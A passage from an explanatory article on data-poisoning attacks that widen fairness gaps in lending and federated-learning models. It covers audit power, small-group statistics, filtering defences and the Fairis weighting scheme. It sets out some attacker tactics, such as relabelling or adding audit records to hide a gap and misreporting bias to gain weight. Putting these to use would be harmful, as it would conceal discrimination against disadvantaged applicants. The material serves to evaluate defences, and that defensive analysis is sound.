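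The next table uses the earlier example, in which applicants' probabilities of repaying are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the attacker reverses the most borderline decisions. It shows the smallest attack that the lender would have an 80% chance of detecting, assuming two groups of equal size and no gap between them in the clean model. The accuracy lost is in brackets.

| What the lender compares | 200 test cases | 1,443 test cases |
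|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of two models, different cases | SPD of 0.72 (12.9 points) | SPD of 0.43 (4.6 points) |
| Accuracy of two models, same cases | SPD of 0.67 (11.3 points) | SPD of 0.35 (3.1 points) |
| Approval rates of the two groups | SPD of 0.19 (0.9 points) | SPD of 0.07 (0.1 points) |

Testing both models on the same cases, rather than different ones, lowers the smallest detectable loss of accuracy by about a third with 1,443 test cases, but by only about an eighth with 200. The benefit is smaller with 200 cases because the attacker can reverse about a third of all decisions before the lender is likely to notice. When the models disagree that often, chance error is almost as large as it would be with different cases.

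The check in the last row doesn't require a clean model or even true labels. An attacker who faces only an accuracy check will try to widen the gap between groups as much as possible while barely reducing accuracy, but if the lender measures the gap, every increase makes the attack easier to detect, even when accuracy doesn't fall. To have a reasonable chance of escaping the audit with 200 cases, an attacker would have to keep the SPD below about 0.2.

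A gap between groups can exist without an attack. The lender in the original example had an SPD of 0.36 before any poisoning, so it would need to know what gap to expect before blaming an outsider. It would have good reason to investigate the gap whatever the cause.

### Small groups

The standard error of the SPD is

√(r_A(1 − r_A)/n_A + r_B(1 − r_B)/n_B),

where r is each group's approval rate and n its number of test cases. Suppose the lender tests 150 people from group A and only 50 from group B, with the original approval rates of 70% and 34%. The standard error is 0.077, so the 95% interval for the SPD runs from 0.21 to 0.51. An attack that raised the true SPD from 0.36 to 0.46 could easily go unnoticed. Testing a million people from group A would only reduce the standard error to 0.067, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 people in group B.

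The equal opportunity difference is even harder to measure because it uses only the people who would repay. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) makes this point about medical models, where the number of positive cases in the smaller group sets the effective sample size. If 20 of the 50 people in group B and 90 of the 150 in group A would repay, and the true positive rates are 70% for B and 90% for A, the difference is 0.20 with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.41. That interval includes zero, so the lender couldn't rule out that the groups are treated equally.

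Small groups also cause false alarms. If the model approved half of each group, the true SPD would be zero, but with groups of 150 and 50 cases, chance alone would produce a measured SPD of about 0.065 on average. A lender that treated anything above 0.1 as unfair would wrongly flag this model about 22% of the time.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, found the same problem in real data. They split COMPAS into training and test sets in 20 ways and audited the resulting models. For one small group, the 0.1 threshold found a violation in roughly half of the splits, while a test based on confidence intervals never found a significant one. In a large group from Adult, the threshold missed a gap that was below 0.1 but statistically significant. They also calculated that if a model rejects 90% of people overall, an audit cannot find significant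 evidence of unfair treatment in a group of fewer than 35, even if the model rejects everyone in it.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) tested detection on artificial data in which the true positive rate was known to be 85% in a very large group and 70% in several small ones.

| Positive cases in the small group | Runs in which the test found the gap |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 9% |
| 34 | about 45% |
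| 120 | about 95% |

The test found a gap about 7% of the time in groups that had none, so with five positive cases it detected real gaps hardly more often than it raised false alarms. The paper recommends treating groups with so few positive cases as unresolved instead of fair. An auditor can collect more data, combine similar groups, or examine how the system makes decisions and which features it uses. For a lender worried about poison, that would include checking where the group's training records came from.

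If an attacker targets one small group, merging it with groups the attack didn't affect shrinks the measured gap and makes the attack harder to detect.

### Missing group records and poisoned audit data

Some lenders don't record sex or race, so they can't compare the groups directly. They could guess people's groups from names or addresses, but wrong guesses usually shrink the measured gap. If 20% of the people in each guessed group really belong to the other one, and the mistakes are unrelated to the model's decisions, the measured SPD is only 60% of the true one, so 0.36 becomes about 0.22. The chance error doesn't shrink with it, so the lender needs almost three times as many cases for the same sensitivity. If the model bases its decisions on the same addresses the lender uses to guess groups, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

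Poisoned audit data are a more serious problem. The tests in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), for example, assume that the audit records are independent draws from the real population. An attacker who supplies some of those records breaks that assumption, and auditing more records from the same source doesn't fix this.

In the lender's original table, the model wrongly refuses 12 of the 40 people in group B who would repay. If an attacker relabels those 12 as defaulters in the audit data, group B's true positive rate appears to be 28 out of 28. The equal opportunity difference falls from 0.20 to 0.10, now in group B's favour, and measured accuracy rises from 80% to 86%. The SPD stays at 0.36 because it doesn't depend on labels, so it is worth including in the audit even when error rates matter more. But an attacker who can also add records could lower the measured SPD.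 For instance, adding 50 invented group B applicants with excellent histories, all approved by the model, would raise the group's apparent approval rate to 56% and reduce the SPD to 0.14.

The best protection is a test set drawn from a source that outsiders can't add to or alter, with outcomes and group labels that someone has checked. A lender might use a random sample of its past customers, although that sample would contain no outcomes for applicants the lender refused.

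### What training behaviour can reveal

A large gap between training and validation accuracy can reveal memorised poison. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that victims of label flipping may see abnormal test errors, though only after training the model. The gap can disappear if the validation data come from the same poisoned pool, and He and colleagues designed their attack to avoid creating one. It can also be a false alarm, because flexible models such as deep decision trees can show a large gap without any attack.

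Defenders can learn more from the loss on individual training samples. If a few false records contradict thousands of genuine ones, an ordinary model will keep getting them wrong, as it did in Chang and colleagues' tests at ε = 0.1. A lender could then review the records with the highest loss.

That approach can backfire when there is a lot of poison. At ε = 1, the naive Bayes model in the earlier example is right about all 1,000 poisoned records. Its only mistakes are on 400 genuine people, the 200 in group A who defaulted and the 200 in group B who repaid. If the lender deleted every training record the model got wrong, it would remove those 400 people's records and keep all the poison. In the remaining data, everyone in group A repaid and everyone in group B defaulted.

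Checking each record against its neighbours can fail in the same way. *SAGE* describes a method that flags a record if its label differs from the most common label among similar records. Of the 100 identical applicants from earlier, 70 repaid and 30 defaulted. Adding 41 false defaults brings the defaults to 71, so "defaulted" becomes the most common label and the method would flag the 70 people who repaid.

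Even when there is little poison, unusual records often belong to people in small groups. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Like Oil and Water*, using photographs of birds and celebrities, with backdoors and other attacks that weren't aimed at fairness. They tested a defence called EPIc, which repeatedly removes training samples whose effect on the model differs from that of the others. It removed nearly all of the poison, and samples from the smallest group at about the same rate.

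They compared this with a version of EPIc that couldn't remove anyone in a small group. The unmodified defence lowered accuracy in the worst-treated group by 3.2 to 14.3 points. The largest drop was on the celebrity photographs, from 54.8% to 40.5%, while overall accuracy stayed at about 94%. A lender that filtered its data this way could create a gap between groups while trying to prevent one, and its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the gap.

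Some developers give hard samples more weight to help small groups, but this can also strengthen a poisoning attack. One such method trains a first model and then repeats the samples that model got wrong. The repeated samples included about 95% of the smallest group but also at least 98% of the poison. On the celebrity photographs, a backdoor worked 97.7% of the time with this method, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poison out of the repeated samples.

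Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, flipping the labels of the easiest group is likely to produce poison with a higher loss than genuine samples from any group. Any cut-off that includes most of a small group will therefore also include the poison. This harms methods that repeat hard samples more than it harms filters. If the poison has the highest loss, a lender that knew exactly how many records to remove could remove the poison first. In practice the lender wouldn't know that number, and the tests with EPIc show what happens when a filter removes too many records.

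Repeated training runs can reveal an unstable model. If the SPD changes from 0.2 to 0.6 when the lender retrains on a slightly different sample, the cause could be poisoning, but it could also be a small group or a neural network's random starting point. Retraining on the same data with new random starting points measures only part of the uncertainty. Wang points out that a model's results can be identical in every run and still depend on which cases happened to be in the test set.

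Stable results don't rule out poison either, because every run in the network-intrusion test reached the same degraded solution. A modest attack can also take many runs to detect. Detecting an average increase of 0.05 in the equalized odds difference with 80% probability would take about 31 clean runs and 31 poisoned ones, given how much Chang and colleagues' clean models varied between runs. A lender under attack can't make this comparison because it has only poisoned runs.

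A lender that knows which broker supplied each record can do better by retraining without each broker's records in turn and comparing the models on the same trusted test cases. If leaving out one broker who supplied 3% of the data cuts the SPD by 0.1, that broker's records are worth inspecting. The cause could be innocent, for example if the broker mostly serves one group. An attacker who spread the poison across many brokers would be harder to find.

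### Fairis

In federated learning, the server never sees the records, so it can't filter them or audit the groups itself. *Fairis* has each participant measure the equal opportunity difference of its own model on its own data and report the result. The server then gives participant k the weight

ω_k = (η − F_k) / Σ_j (η − F_j),

where F_k is the reported difference and η is a number slightly above 1. Suppose three participants report 0.85, 0.22 and 0.18, and η is 1.01. Subtracting each report from 1.01 gives 0.16, 0.79 and 0.83, which add up to 1.78. The weights are therefore 9%, 44% and 47%, whereas equal weighting would give each participant a third.

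The proof that reporting more bias always means less weight is short. If S is the total of η − F_j for everyone else, then

1/ω_k = 1 + S/(η − F_k).

As F_k rises, η − F_k shrinks, so the right-hand side grows and the weight falls. Because η is above 1, the weight never reaches zero, so an honest participant with a large gap, who may hold most of the data about a disadvantaged group, still contributes. The server also limits the size of each update, since an attacker could otherwise offset a small weight with a huge update.

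The main test had three participants, one of them malicious. The attacker trained its model to widen the gap between groups while limiting its mistakes, much like the attacker in Kasyap and colleagues' study. The results below are averages over three runs on Taiwan Credit, a set of 30,000 credit card customers grouped by sex.

| Attack strength | Change in attacker's accuracy | Attacker's equal opportunity difference | Attacker's weight | Reduction from one third |
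|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 points | 0.527 | 0.268 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 points | 0.550 | 0.198 | 41% |
| 1 | 3.8 points | 0.567 | 0.152 | 54% |
| 2 | 11.1 points | 0.692 | 0.048 | 86% |

The abstract describes a 41% to 54% reduction against an attacker who stays within 0.04 of benign accuracy. That range covers the middle two rows. The weakest attack also stayed within 0.04, but its weight fell by only 20%.

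The other datasets were less encouraging. On German Credit, only the weakest attack stayed within 0.04, and its weight fell by 3%. On Adult, the attacker received slightly more than a third of the weight at every strength except the highest. A participant gets more than an equal share whenever its reported gap is below the average, and the honest participants on Adult already had large gaps.

Reducing the attacker's weight did not always make the honest participants' models fairer. At the highest attack strength, their average equal opportunity difference on Taiwan Credit was 0.409 with *Fairis* and 0.542 with equal weights. On Adult, *Fairis* did slightly worse, at 0.510 compared with 0.479 for equal weights. The German Credit result is unclear because the text and the table give different figures, which lead to different conclusions about whether *Fairis* did better than weighting participants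 by their number of records. At this strength the attacker's accuracy differed from normal by 11 to 20 points, so these figures are weak evidence of how the defence would perform against a hidden attack.

The defence also depends on honest reports. If the participant with a gap of 0.85 in the example reported 0.20 instead, its weight would rise from 9% to 33%. Verifying the sender wouldn't help, because the server still couldn't tell whether the figure was right. Chance errors also tend to reduce the weight of a participant with few people in one group, because they make its measured gap larger than its true gap.

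The overall gap between groups can be large even when every report is honest. Suppose one lender has 99 repaying applicants from group A and one from group B, and its model approves all of them. Another lender has one from group A and 99 from group B, and its model refuses all of them. Each lender truthfully reports a difference of zero between the groups, and the server gives both full credit for fairness. Across the two lenders, 99% of group A's repaying applicants get a loan, compared with 1% of group B's.
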